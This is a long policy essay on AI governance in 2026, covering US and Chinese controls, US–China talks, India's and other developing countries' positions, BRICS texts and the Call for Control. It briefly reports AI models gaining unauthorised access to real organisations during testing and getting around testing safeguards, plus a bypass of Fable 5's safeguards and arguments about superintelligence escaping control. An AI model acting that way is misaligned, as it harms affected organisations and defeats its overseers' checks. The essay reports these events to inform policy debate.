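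The main federal measure, Executive Order 14409, places little burden on companies. The order, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to certain frontier models before release. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, note that it is voluntary and expressly rules out any licence or permit requirement. It also gives officials no clear task during the 30 days beyond deciding whether a model is covered. Separately, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Even waiting the full 30 days would reduce America's roughly six-month lead by only about a month.

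State law is somewhat stricter. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not limit what they may train.

Informal pressure has sometimes gone further than the written rules. In June 2026 OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. Altman said publicly that the process was not quite "optimal". *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the administration also asked Anthropic to withdraw a model voluntarily, and that Amodei resisted.

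When Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, the department penalised the company by labelling it a "supply-chain risk". A presidential memorandum of 5 June directs agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. Developers that want federal work therefore have a reason to drop limits they would otherwise have kept.

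Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued in Persuasion that voluntary reviews and export controls treat AI as a cyberweapon and miss the main danger, that superintelligence would escape human control whoever built it. Miotti wants the United States to ban superintelligence development at home and then negotiate an international ban. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the administration's AI talks with China, says Chinese models are behind AI-based attacks and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. This is a fair objection to the United States stopping alone, but it does not address Miotti's proposal, under which Chinese laboratories would stop too.

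### The June bar on foreign nationals

The US government's most forceful action against a released model came in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. On 12 June, an export control directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. The directive, which Anthropic described that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), also covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

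The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic thought the government had overreacted. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but if the company was right, the order denied foreigners an ability they could easily get elsewhere.

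On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. In a letter to the company, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the controls were lifted because Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed. Anthropic separately promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas important to national security.

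The directive showed that the US government can remove a frontier model from the market within hours, without a new law. It did not limit what Anthropic could train, although a longer bar on its foreign staff might have slowed its research. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases across the industry. A future administration that wanted a pause on releases could therefore try to impose one through export law. The present administration used this power to keep a model from foreigners. A Commerce spokesman quoted by Fortune (2026) said the aim was to keep America the "global leader in AI" while protecting its security.

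### Chips and rented computing power

American limits on China are far more detailed than American limits on American companies. The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China, and the best chip Chinese companies can buy, with a licence, is Nvidia's H200. But they could rent better chips abroad, because the Commerce Department had long advised that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the November 2026 rule restricting remote access as a major departure from that advice. Companies may have grounds to challenge the rule in court, because the department had earlier supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently believing it needed the legislation.

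The new rule took effect on 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the regulators' measure of chip power. That is roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. A frontier training run takes tens of thousands, so the rule covers many customers who rent too little computing power to train a frontier model. It can also apply to chips installed long ago if the data centre's owner starts renting them to Chinese customers.

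The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce sees a higher risk that someone will divert them. American companies that run data centres in these countries are exempt, according to The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips*. Local companies face paperwork and delays that their American competitors avoid, so the rule may increase American ownership of computing power there.

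The rule also formally cancels the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on exporting the weights of advanced models (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The Trump administration had already said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, so the practical change is small. But the weights control was one of the few federal measures that would have restricted what American developers could do with their own models.

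According to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*, the Institute for Progress estimated in October that rented machines would supply about 24% of China's computing power by the end of 2026 and 31% by the end of 2027, with about three-quarters of the machines in South-East Asia. The 2026 figure is a little higher than ChinaTalk's estimate of about a fifth. The Institute for Progress made its forecast before the rule existed, so the 2027 figure is better read as the share of computing power China could lose.

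Much of the cost may fall on Malaysia, which had no part in the decision. It attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the rule may endanger projects that depend on Chinese demand. Malaysia has told its data centres to comply (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Global News, *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*).

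Concern about AI safety seems to have had little to do with the rule. The government said it was meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around the existing chip ban. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and Commerce issued it on 16 November, days after Nvidia's chief executive resigned over ties to a Chinese businesswoman whose former company had been suspected of diverting chips. Trump suggested that Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on that company to avoid a "blow up" with China.

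### What Beijing asks of its own developers

Chinese leaders speak about controlling AI more readily than Trump does. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the state news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). He had stressed in Washington in September that both countries were responsible for keeping AI under control. Neither statement commits China to stop training any model.

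China's binding rules are stricter than American federal law on what developers may offer the public. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to meet requirements on content, training data and personal information. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and register its algorithms with the authorities. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content. But the 2023 rules exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China, so a Chinese laboratory can train and study a dangerous model without breaking them. The rules also have a large political purpose, since they forbid content that challenges the state.

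In September 2026 China published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which offers guidance, not legal limits. Reddy notes that the framework supports sharing information about risks with other countries and cooperating on ways to test models. Chinese officials have discussed with companies whether to restrict overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models. This would resemble the American bar of June 2026 because it would limit foreigners' use of the models but let Chinese companies keep improving them.

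China continues to expand its AI industry. Its core AI companies had revenues or output worth over 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion) in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). At its annual AI conference in July 2026, the government published an action plan that included more computing infrastructure. Chinese companies have ordered few H200 chips, even though the United States allows the sales. Bessent attributes this to China's effort to build its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, so it may not be a sign of restraint. He thinks China is still many years behind.

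China can also restrict supplies to others. In October 2025 it announced export controls on rare earths that could have affected makers of advanced chips worldwide, then suspended the controls the next month under a trade truce with the United States.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Training frontier models | No national limit | No national limit |
| Releasing models at home | Voluntary government access before release, and occasional requests to delay | Security assessments and registration for many public services |
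| Foreigners' use of its models | Barred for two Anthropic models for 18 days | Officials have discussed limits |
| Supplies to rivals | Ban on the best chips, licences for weaker ones, limits on rented computing power | Rare-earth controls, announced and then suspended |
| Military use | Human control of nuclear decisions, and an unwritten understanding on major military action | The same |

### What the two governments have agreed

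In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first agreement between the two governments on military AI. It applies to both militaries but is narrow. It does not prevent either side from using AI to detect missile launches, choose targets or advise commanders, and it includes no inspections. It also required little sacrifice, because neither leader had much reason to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

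Talks under Trump began with his visit to Beijing in May 2026. At the end of Xi's return visit in September, the White House announced a US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel and promised to speed up work on military crisis communications. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that the White House did not explain which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

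The governments have committed only to meet for the dialogue and communicate through the channel, but a working channel could lead to some restraint at home. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy interviewed by VOA, says each government would first need to make its major AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. One trigger might be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks they would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. The July incidents might have met Triolo's test but not Chan's. According to VOA (2026), the channel was not yet operating by mid-November, and the two sides still relied on direct contact between senior officials.

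The Shenzhen understanding of November 2026 covers more military activity but is less certain. Bessent announced it in a television interview the day after the leaders met. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and also that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first description would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might not. It is also unclear how much a person must do to count as involved, and an officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation might qualify.

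No written statement from the talks includes the understanding. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin published a four-point declaration in Shenzhen, but it covered strategic stability, international security, oil supplies and UN reform. Xinhua's account of Xi's remarks, as Rediff quotes it, mentions human control of AI in general but not military decisions. Without a shared text, either government could later deny that a particular weapon broke the agreement, or that the agreement existed.

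Both militaries also have reasons to give AI a larger role in their decisions. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to decide faster than its opponents. Seven weeks before Shenzhen, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Liao nevertheless supports the Shenzhen understanding. He reasons that commanders under wartime pressure may come to rely on machine recommendations unless someone has specified which decisions humans must make, which the understanding does not do.

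None of these steps limits how capable either country's AI can become. Bessent himself said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". Chris McGuire, the former US official who analysed the June order for ChinaTalk, thinks the relationship may not allow much more than September's modest results. He argues that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. This fits the model of Roussel and colleagues, in which a small gap makes the trailing state much less willing to pause. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University sees a more modest use for the talks, as a way for each side to explain the risks it sees and what it can do about them within its own system. Such conversations might eventually change how severe each government thinks a catastrophe would be, and the model's results largely depend on that judgement.

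### Competing for follower states

The two leading states also compete for the support of countries that build no frontier models. The American programme is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Its first partners were mostly rich allies such as Japan and Australia. Ten more countries joined in June 2026, including Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama, bringing the total to 24 signatories. The founding declaration is not legally binding. At the June summit, the United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement that Tanner and colleagues describe as supporting a "pro-growth approach" to AI.

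Pax Silica offers members investment and a place in American supply chains. The State Department plans to fund three projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each, starting with a system in Panama that would track shipments of chips and minerals and speed them through ports. In November the United States and nine partners, including India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, signed another declaration promising to cooperate against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. Members are therefore helping to enforce limits on others, while the declarations include no limits on the United States itself. But inspectors would need a record of where chips go if the leading states ever agreed to restrict training.

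China's main programme is the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries, including China, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The other members include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, and most of the rest are African or Asian (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). Xi presented the organisation as China's answer to "the call of the Global South". The agreement calls for beneficial, safe and fair AI, but Xinhua's report of the founding mentions no limit on any member's models. Because the organisation is based in Shanghai, China has more influence over it than over UN bodies in New York or Geneva.

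China also offers training, and in 2024 it promised to run ten AI workshops and seminars for developing countries by the end of 2025. Its companies' open-weight models probably matter more, because anyone can use them without joining a programme. In return, China gains goodwill, users for its technology and diplomatic support, with little harm to its own development.

Countries can belong to both groups. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and the Chinese-led organisation in July. Membership does not protect a country from American controls. Singapore was one of Pax Silica's first partners and signed the November declaration, but Commerce imposed the new chip licensing requirement on Singapore the day after the State Department announced the declaration. The United Arab Emirates also signed the declaration, and chips going there now need a licence unless only preapproved companies are involved.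 Indonesia and Brazil, which signed the Shanghai agreement, face the same licensing requirement as Singapore.

### How the rivalry affects restraint

Competition for follower states discourages some kinds of restraint. If Washington delays a model or bars foreigners from it, other countries have a reason to turn to Chinese models. The June bar led some European lawmakers to call American control over access a "kill switch" and to argue that the EU needed its own AI. China faces the same problem with open weights, since closing its best models would remove one of its main attractions. Both governments have promised other countries growth and access, and a proposal to slow AI down would contradict much of that promise.

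The effect on frontier training is probably smaller. The leading states were racing for economic and military reasons before either programme existed, and no follower state is a large enough customer to change that. The two governments also kept talking despite their rivalry. They agreed on the incident channel two months after China founded its organisation, and Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days after the new chip rule, although China said it would answer the rule with "necessary measures".

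The chip controls could harm restraint more than the competition for members does. They give China a reason to build its own supply of chips, and a country that makes its own is harder to monitor through a few foreign manufacturers. They also make an American offer of mutual limits look like another attempt to keep China behind. Supporters of the controls can reply that they leave a rival with fewer chips to hide. They can also repeat Aschenbrenner's argument for using an American lead to do safety work, but current federal policy does not require any company to do so.

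China has discussed limits on its most advanced models. If it keeps those models within the country, follower states will lose their main alternative to American models, and each leading state will risk losing fewer customers when it delays a release. Both would then find it easier to keep a joint limit on releasing dangerous models, although follower states would bear much of the burden by losing access.

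## What governments of developing countries have said and done

At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, 128 delegations spoke about AI, compared with five in 2022. Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, who chaired the debate, gave these figures in closing remarks quoted in The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). The speeches are better evidence of what developing countries want from others than of what they would give up.

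Governments of developing countries make three distinct demands. They want to help write international standards and treaties. They want to be able to buy, download or adapt good models, and to get the chips to run them. Some also want to develop their own AI without outside limits. Only this third demand conflicts directly with a cap on frontier training, because a country could have a full vote on the rules and cheap access to existing models and still accept a cap.

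### India's reason for not pausing

India has explained its position more fully than any other developing country. On 21 September 2026, after the heads of several American AI companies had called for slower development, officials at India's IT ministry told the Press Trust of India that "there is no reason we should pause any of our research". They said that India was not at the frontier and that the trouble came from frontier models. According to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026), the officials added that India had never necessarily meant to build such models and was concentrating on applications for its own people. In response to recent incidents with AI agents, they promised stricter rules on how quickly and in what detail companies must report such incidents.

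The officials explained why India should continue its AI research, but they gave no reason to oppose a limit on anyone else's. If Indian research is well below the frontier, a cap on frontier training would not affect it.

Some Indian companies are more ambitious than the ministry. Sarvam has built government-backed models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and plans one with a trillion, according to Kumari's *Why India needs to keep its AI push going*. Size alone would not put that model at the frontier, but restrictions with a low compute threshold might cover it.

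Five days after the ministry's comments, Foreign Minister S. Jaishankar told the General Assembly that every nation has a right to shape its own AI ecosystem, including "the development of its own models". His only condition, according to NDTV's *Every Nation Has Right To Shape Its AI Ecosystem*, was that models and their deployment should fit the nation's goals and priorities. He also complained that the misuse of AI was worsening bias.

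The ministry's reason would no longer apply if an Indian company reached the AI frontier, but Jaishankar's principle still would. That principle resembles India's objection to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In both cases, India's stated principle and its interest support the same position, so the speech does not show which would matter more in a negotiation.

### What India is building

The Indian government's main programme is the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,372 crore (a little over $1 billion) over five years. The five American companies in Goldman Sachs's projection are projected to spend about that much every 12 hours in 2026.

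The mission is using this money to support 20 proposals for Indian models, of which 12 are for large language models and eight for small ones. Kumari lists speech, video, healthcare and multilingual models among them. By July 2026 the government had also approved 237 projects and allocated them 9.3 million hours on GPUs, the chips most used for AI.

Private companies supply the chips, and the government makes them available cheaply, at about ₹115 an hour. The companies had provided more than 38,000 chips after three rounds of bidding, and the government expects the total to pass 50,000, according to Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026). Running continuously, 38,000 chips could supply all 9.3 million allocated hours in about ten days. The comparison is rough, because many chips arrived only in January, but it fits Rhodium Group's finding that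 much of India's compute goes unused at home. The government now offers to guarantee the use of new chips for up to five years, presumably because suppliers doubt they will find enough customers.

A pool of this size could in theory support a small frontier training run, but 15 companies supply the chips and hundreds of projects share them. India's distance from the frontier therefore partly results from how it has chosen to spend its money. A different government could spend differently, although it would still depend on imports. In July 2026 the cabinet approved a ₹127,500 crore chip-making programme, about twelve times the size of the AI mission, but Financial Express' *Regulations, risks, and open source* (2026) notes that the AI chips in use today come from abroad.

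### Access to foreign models

In June 2026, soon after the United States barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, India's Prime Minister Narendra Modi told the G7 group of rich democracies that "all democratic nations should have access to such AI models" because they need them to protect critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. He also asked for common standards and testing, modelled on the international rules for aviation and shipping (Business Standard's *At G7 Summit, PM Modi says access to AI must be broad*).

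Modi therefore asked for both access and shared rules in the same speech, and he limited the access to democracies. Such statements depend a good deal on their audience. Three months later, at a BRICS summit, India signed a declaration that favours wider access for every country, including China and Iran.

India joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain coalition, on 20 February 2026. India's IT secretary, S. Krishnan, signed on the sidelines of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, according to CircleID's *AI: The Squandered Opportunity in India*, an opinion piece that describes the decision as a turn towards Washington. Joining did not give India secure access to American models, since the June bar applied to Indians too.

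By October, Krishnan was warning that foreign proprietary models could send Indian data abroad and be trained on it. The government wants more use of open-weight models, which can run inside the country, and he described a "judicious mix" of measures to preserve India's strategic autonomy. After companies restricted some of their models in India, the investor Aakrit Vaish told TechCrunch that the restrictions could push Indian start-ups towards open models too.

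If India shifted to open-weight models, it would have more reason to oppose a rule against publishing the weights of strong models, because such a rule would remove its protection against another American bar. The shift would also make India rely more on models from China, the rival it has most reason not to depend on.

### The argument inside India

Two days after the BRICS declaration, the Delhi newspaper The Pioneer published *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, by the commentator Mithun MK (2026). Mithun MK wants India to open talks with the United States, China and other frontier states on a temporary pause that outsiders can verify. Independent evaluators would work inside the frontier companies, with access to training systems and incident reports. Governments would agree on capability levels that trigger more testing or a temporary halt, and would set a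 fixed date to review the agreement.

MK is sceptical of predictions of human extinction and relies on failures that companies have already reported. Anthropic, for example, reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. He is also concerned that a pause could preserve the American and Chinese lead, so he would combine it with wider access, public computing and systems for local languages.

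The proposal answers the freeze argument better than a simple halt would, but the pause and the wider access it calls for could conflict. If wider access means publishing the weights of strong models, it would spread some of the capabilities that the pause is supposed to contain. India would also have little to offer in the talks, because its developers have no frontier work to stop. MK concedes that the Modi government has not yet made the harder case that some technical progress may need to slow.

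Most prominent objections to slowing down concern something other than a pause in frontier training. Ravi Venkatesan, who founded an Indian policy institute, told CNA that slowing the adoption of AI was "neither feasible nor desirable" for India. Foreign companies would keep selling AI to Indian customers, so restraint at home would only stop Indian firms and workers from sharing the gains. This is a strong argument against India restricting its own use of AI, but not against a pause in frontier training abroad, which would leave Indian firms free to adopt any AI that already exists.

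Export industries have the most at stake in adopting AI. India's IT and outsourcing companies earned about $315 billion in the 2026 financial year, and multinational companies employ 2.36 million people at technology and operations centres in the country, according to CNA's *‘Neither feasible nor desirable’*. Achyuta Ghosh of the advisory firm HFS Research says foreign clients already expect faster work for less money. If Indian suppliers automate too slowly, clients can go to a competitor or do the work themselves with AI. But automation threatens the junior jobs in which Indian graduates learn the trade, so the industry may keep its contracts and still hire fewer people.

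Two Indian technology executives addressed the slowdown more directly. Sridhar Vembu, co-founder of the software company Zoho, thinks a worldwide pause is unlikely and that India shouldn't wait for one. He would spend on basic research across many fields instead of trying to match American budgets. Pratyush Kumar, co-founder of Sarvam, called AI a "weapon system" and wants India to speed up so that it can defend itself. He has an obvious commercial interest, but his worry about defence is reasonable because a country with no experts in strong models would struggle to test or resist them. However, India could train defenders on existing models, so the worry is more a reason to build expertise than to reject a cap.

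Jaspreet Bindra, who runs an AI training firm, suggested a limit India could apply alone. He would let general adoption continue but slow the use of AI in hiring, credit, welfare, healthcare and workplace surveillance, where mistakes can do permanent harm. Unlike a frontier cap, this would restrict things Indian companies and officials do now.

### The BRICS declaration

BRICS is a group of 11 large developing and emerging countries, including Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. Its leaders unanimously adopted a 140-point declaration in New Delhi in September 2026, according to *BRICS Declaration 2026* (2026). In the main AI passage, reproduced in Mint's *BRICS leaders call for wider AI access, stronger global cooperation* (2026), they call international cooperation essential for "enhancing accessibility of AI resources while ensuring its safety, security, inclusiveness and reliability".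 They also want cooperation to mitigate "potential risks", which the passage does not define.

The Tribune's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation* (2026) summarises other passages, which cover AI in factories, power grids, finance, hospitals and schools, and fair payment for people whose work companies use in training. MK criticises the leaders for recognising the risks of AI but offering no restraint on frontier development. They treated safety as one desirable outcome among several, alongside growth and access.

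The leaders also committed to implementing a longer statement on AI that BRICS had adopted in July 2025, which contains all three demands. It calls for the United Nations to be at the centre of AI governance, with a meaningful role for developing countries in setting the rules. It also calls for cooperation to widen access by providing AI technology and "critical components", removing financial barriers and encouraging open-source development. Finally, it declares that every country, whatever its stage of development, has a right to develop AI and to set its own regulations.

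One paragraph of the 2025 statement recommends a "prudent approach" to artificial general intelligence, meaning ethical research and responsible deployment aimed at speeding up economic growth. The leaders warn that a few actors might control the technology and make others dependent on it. They do not mention that it might escape everyone's control, although another paragraph calls for humans to keep ultimate authority over AI. The paragraph on artificial general intelligence sets no threshold and does not call for a halt or inspections, and the whole statement excludes military AI.

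Parts of the statement would make a limit harder to negotiate. The leaders oppose technical standards that work as barriers to market entry for smaller companies and developing economies, and a licence for frontier training could easily look like one. They also encourage open "foundational models", so a ban on releasing strong models would conflict with the statement. An equal ceiling on training fits the statement better, at least if countries below the ceiling received help to catch up.

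However, BRICS texts are weak evidence of what follower states would accept on their own, because every member, including China, has to agree to them. India, Brazil or South Africa might have supported stronger wording, but a declaration that limited frontier training would have restricted only China for now. At the same summit, Xi Jinping proposed BRICS cooperation on open-source AI, which suits both China's companies and the members that download their models.

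The members don't always follow their statement either. In 2025 they wrote that countries must avoid duplicating global AI governance "at all costs", but a year later China, Russia and Brazil were among the founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.

### What other developing countries have asked for

Malaysia hosts many data centres but builds few AI models of its own. Its foreign minister, Mohamad Hasan, told the UN General Assembly that the South "cannot simply become a destination for data centres while decisions about AI are made ...". He objected to developing countries supplying the water, land and electricity for data centres while most of the profit goes abroad. IANS's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* reports that he wanted these countries to be partners in innovation as well as customers.

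The Democratic Republic of the Congo, one of the world's poorest countries, made a similar complaint at a Security Council session that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei also addressed. Foreign Minister Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner said that developing countries should do more than use technology designed elsewhere and accept standards they had little part in shaping. She wanted to keep AI from reproducing the economic imbalances of earlier decades.

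Prime Minister John Briceño of Belize, which has about 400,000 people, gave more attention to the risks. He warned that badly governed AI could deepen inequality, expose critical systems, displace workers and leave poor countries dependent on others' technology and rules. He added that national laws alone could not regulate something that crosses every border. That statement comes closer to asking for international limits than anything in the BRICS texts, and it makes sense from a country whose own laws would have almost no effect on the companies concerned.

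Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, told the BRICS summit of July 2025 that AI must not become "a privilege for a handful of countries" or a tool of manipulation for millionaires, according to BRICS Brasil. In 2024 his government announced a plan to spend about 23 billion reais (roughly $4 billion) on AI by 2028, more than India's mission costs. Brazil also signed the declaration of the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026, though the CircleID essay says Lula had reservations about it. The declaration relies on voluntary cooperation and, according to the essay, never mentions the Global South.

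Kenya's national AI strategy for 2025 to 2030 covers computing infrastructure, data and local research. It is mainly about acquiring AI and using it well. Kenya has also signed the Call for Control, which the next section describes.

| | A say in the rules | Access | Freedom from limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Common standards and testing | Frontier models for all democracies | A right for every nation to develop its own models |
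| BRICS | UN-centred rules, with a real role for developing countries | Technology, components, finance and open-source models | A right for every country to develop AI under its own regulations |
| Malaysia | A part in decisions about AI | A share in innovation, beyond hosting data centres | Not in the reported remarks |
| DR Congo | A part in shaping standards | More than the role of a user | Not in the reported remarks |
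| Belize | Less dependence on rules designed elsewhere | Better public services and wider knowledge | Not in the reported remarks |
| Brazil | Fair and inclusive governance | AI for more than a few countries | Only through the BRICS statement |

News agencies quoted only a few sentences from each speech, so an empty cell in the last column is weak evidence, but the pattern is still plausible. India and the BRICS group, which includes China, have developers that a limit might one day stop, and they insist on a right to develop AI. Malaysia, Congo and Belize have much less to lose from a training cap, and they complain about being excluded from decisions. Their complaint would apply to a treaty that the United States and China wrote alone, but it could give these three countries a reason to sign a treaty they had helped write.

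Several other speakers at the General Assembly focused on building capacity. Laos wanted AI to respect national development priorities, Saudi Arabia described its plans for a network of training centres, and Cameroon linked access to technology to reform of the international financial system. In IANS's account, the clearest request for a rule on frontier models came from Germany, a rich follower state. Its foreign minister, Johann Wadephul, urged countries to agree on common safety requirements for these models. States on both sides of the North–South divide may therefore share a fear of depending on two countries' companies, even if rich and poor states want different remedies.

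### Limits that developing countries have accepted

India's approach to regulation has changed quickly. In November 2025 the government published guidelines that left most of the work to industry, and Krishnan described a "conscious and deliberate approach of not leading with regulation" (Sinha, 2025, *India's New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing*). On 8 October 2026 his minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the "time has come for AI regulation" and promised a consultation paper within a month. At the same event Krishnan said people were now laying out existential risks far more explicitly (Hindustan Times, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month*).

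The AI consultation paper from India's IT ministry (MeitY) is meant to be the first formal step towards an AI law, and it should address who regulates AI and who is responsible for the harm it causes (Hindustan Times, *As it readies AI consultation paper, MeitY weighs sector-specific approach*). In mid-November, NDTV Profit's *AI Models May Need To Pass Tests Before Launch* reported that the government was considering separate safety requirements for the most powerful models and might propose legislation in parliament's budget session. By early December, the paper was late and had no release date. Officials said they kept having to revise it to cover new developments, most recently in advanced models and encryption (Hindustan Times, *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*).

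The officials plan to set broad principles and leave the details to each sector's regulators, such as those for banking or telecommunications. This approach suits a bank's credit-scoring system better than a general-purpose model, which is used across sectors and is not the responsibility of any one sector's regulator.

A rule requiring tests of the most powerful models would also mostly affect foreign companies for now. By the criterion in the first section, it would restrain India's own developers very little. But a foreign company that disliked the tests could keep its newest model out of India, and Indian users would lose some of the access that Modi asked for in June.

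Vietnam's National Assembly passed a binding AI law in December 2025, and since March 2026 companies have had to assess high-risk systems before putting them into use. Brazil's Senate approved a bill in December 2024 that would ban some uses, such as social scoring by the government, and sent it to the lower house. Both measures are forms of restraint, but they govern how people use AI and don't limit the size of the models that developers can train.

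Malaysia has accepted the most expensive limit, the American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies, though it did not choose it. Its compliance shows that a developing country will enforce a costly restriction if a leading state controls something it needs more than the lost business, in this case the supply of chips. Nobody has asked Malaysia to give up the same business to reduce the danger from AI, so its compliance is little evidence of whether it would.

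Neither the refusals nor the promises have been tested. India has declined to pause its AI work, but hardly anyone wanted it to, and Belize and Congo have no frontier developers to restrain. India's planned law could be a better test. The government supports Sarvam, among other companies, and if the law's rules for powerful models covered Sarvam's trillion-parameter model, the government would have to decide whether to hold back a company it has paid to catch up.

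## Which states have voted for or signed limits on AI

In September 2026, leaders from 20 countries signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which asks for international oversight of the most capable AI. Most of these countries are rich, but some are developing, so support for oversight doesn't simply follow the North–South line. Neither of the two leading AI states signed, and signing required very little of a government.

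### What the Call for Control asks for

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call on 21 September, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) contains the full text and list of signatories. The signatories mention recent cases of AI systems getting around testing safeguards and entering real-world systems without permission, and then make three requests.

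They want companies to develop transparent safety protocols that require testing before deployment and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks. They want governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They also want UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

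The Call itself is not binding, although The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) described it as a call for "binding safety measures". It creates no agency or testing regime and defines no thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. Only governments can make a test mandatory, but the leaders addressed their request for testing to companies and did not promise to pass the necessary laws.

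The Call also describes the proposed institution loosely. Støre compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). But the Call doesn't specify who would inspect what, whereas the nuclear agency's inspectors have defined tasks. The signatories want the institution to convene states after AI crosses a threshold, which would not give it the power to stop training before then.

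The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes that the leaders did not ask for a slowdown. Testing before deployment can delay a release, but the company can keep training. Testing alone would not have prevented the July break-ins, because they happened while companies were testing their models. Safer test procedures and faster incident reports might have done more.

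For developing countries, the Call partly meets two of the three demands in the previous section. A UN institution could give them a say in the rules, and they would get help evaluating models, but not buying chips or using models. The Call doesn't affect their freedom to develop AI, because it doesn't limit anyone's models. The leaders also wrote that stronger oversight should not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. A government worried about the freeze argument could quote that sentence.

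### Who signed it

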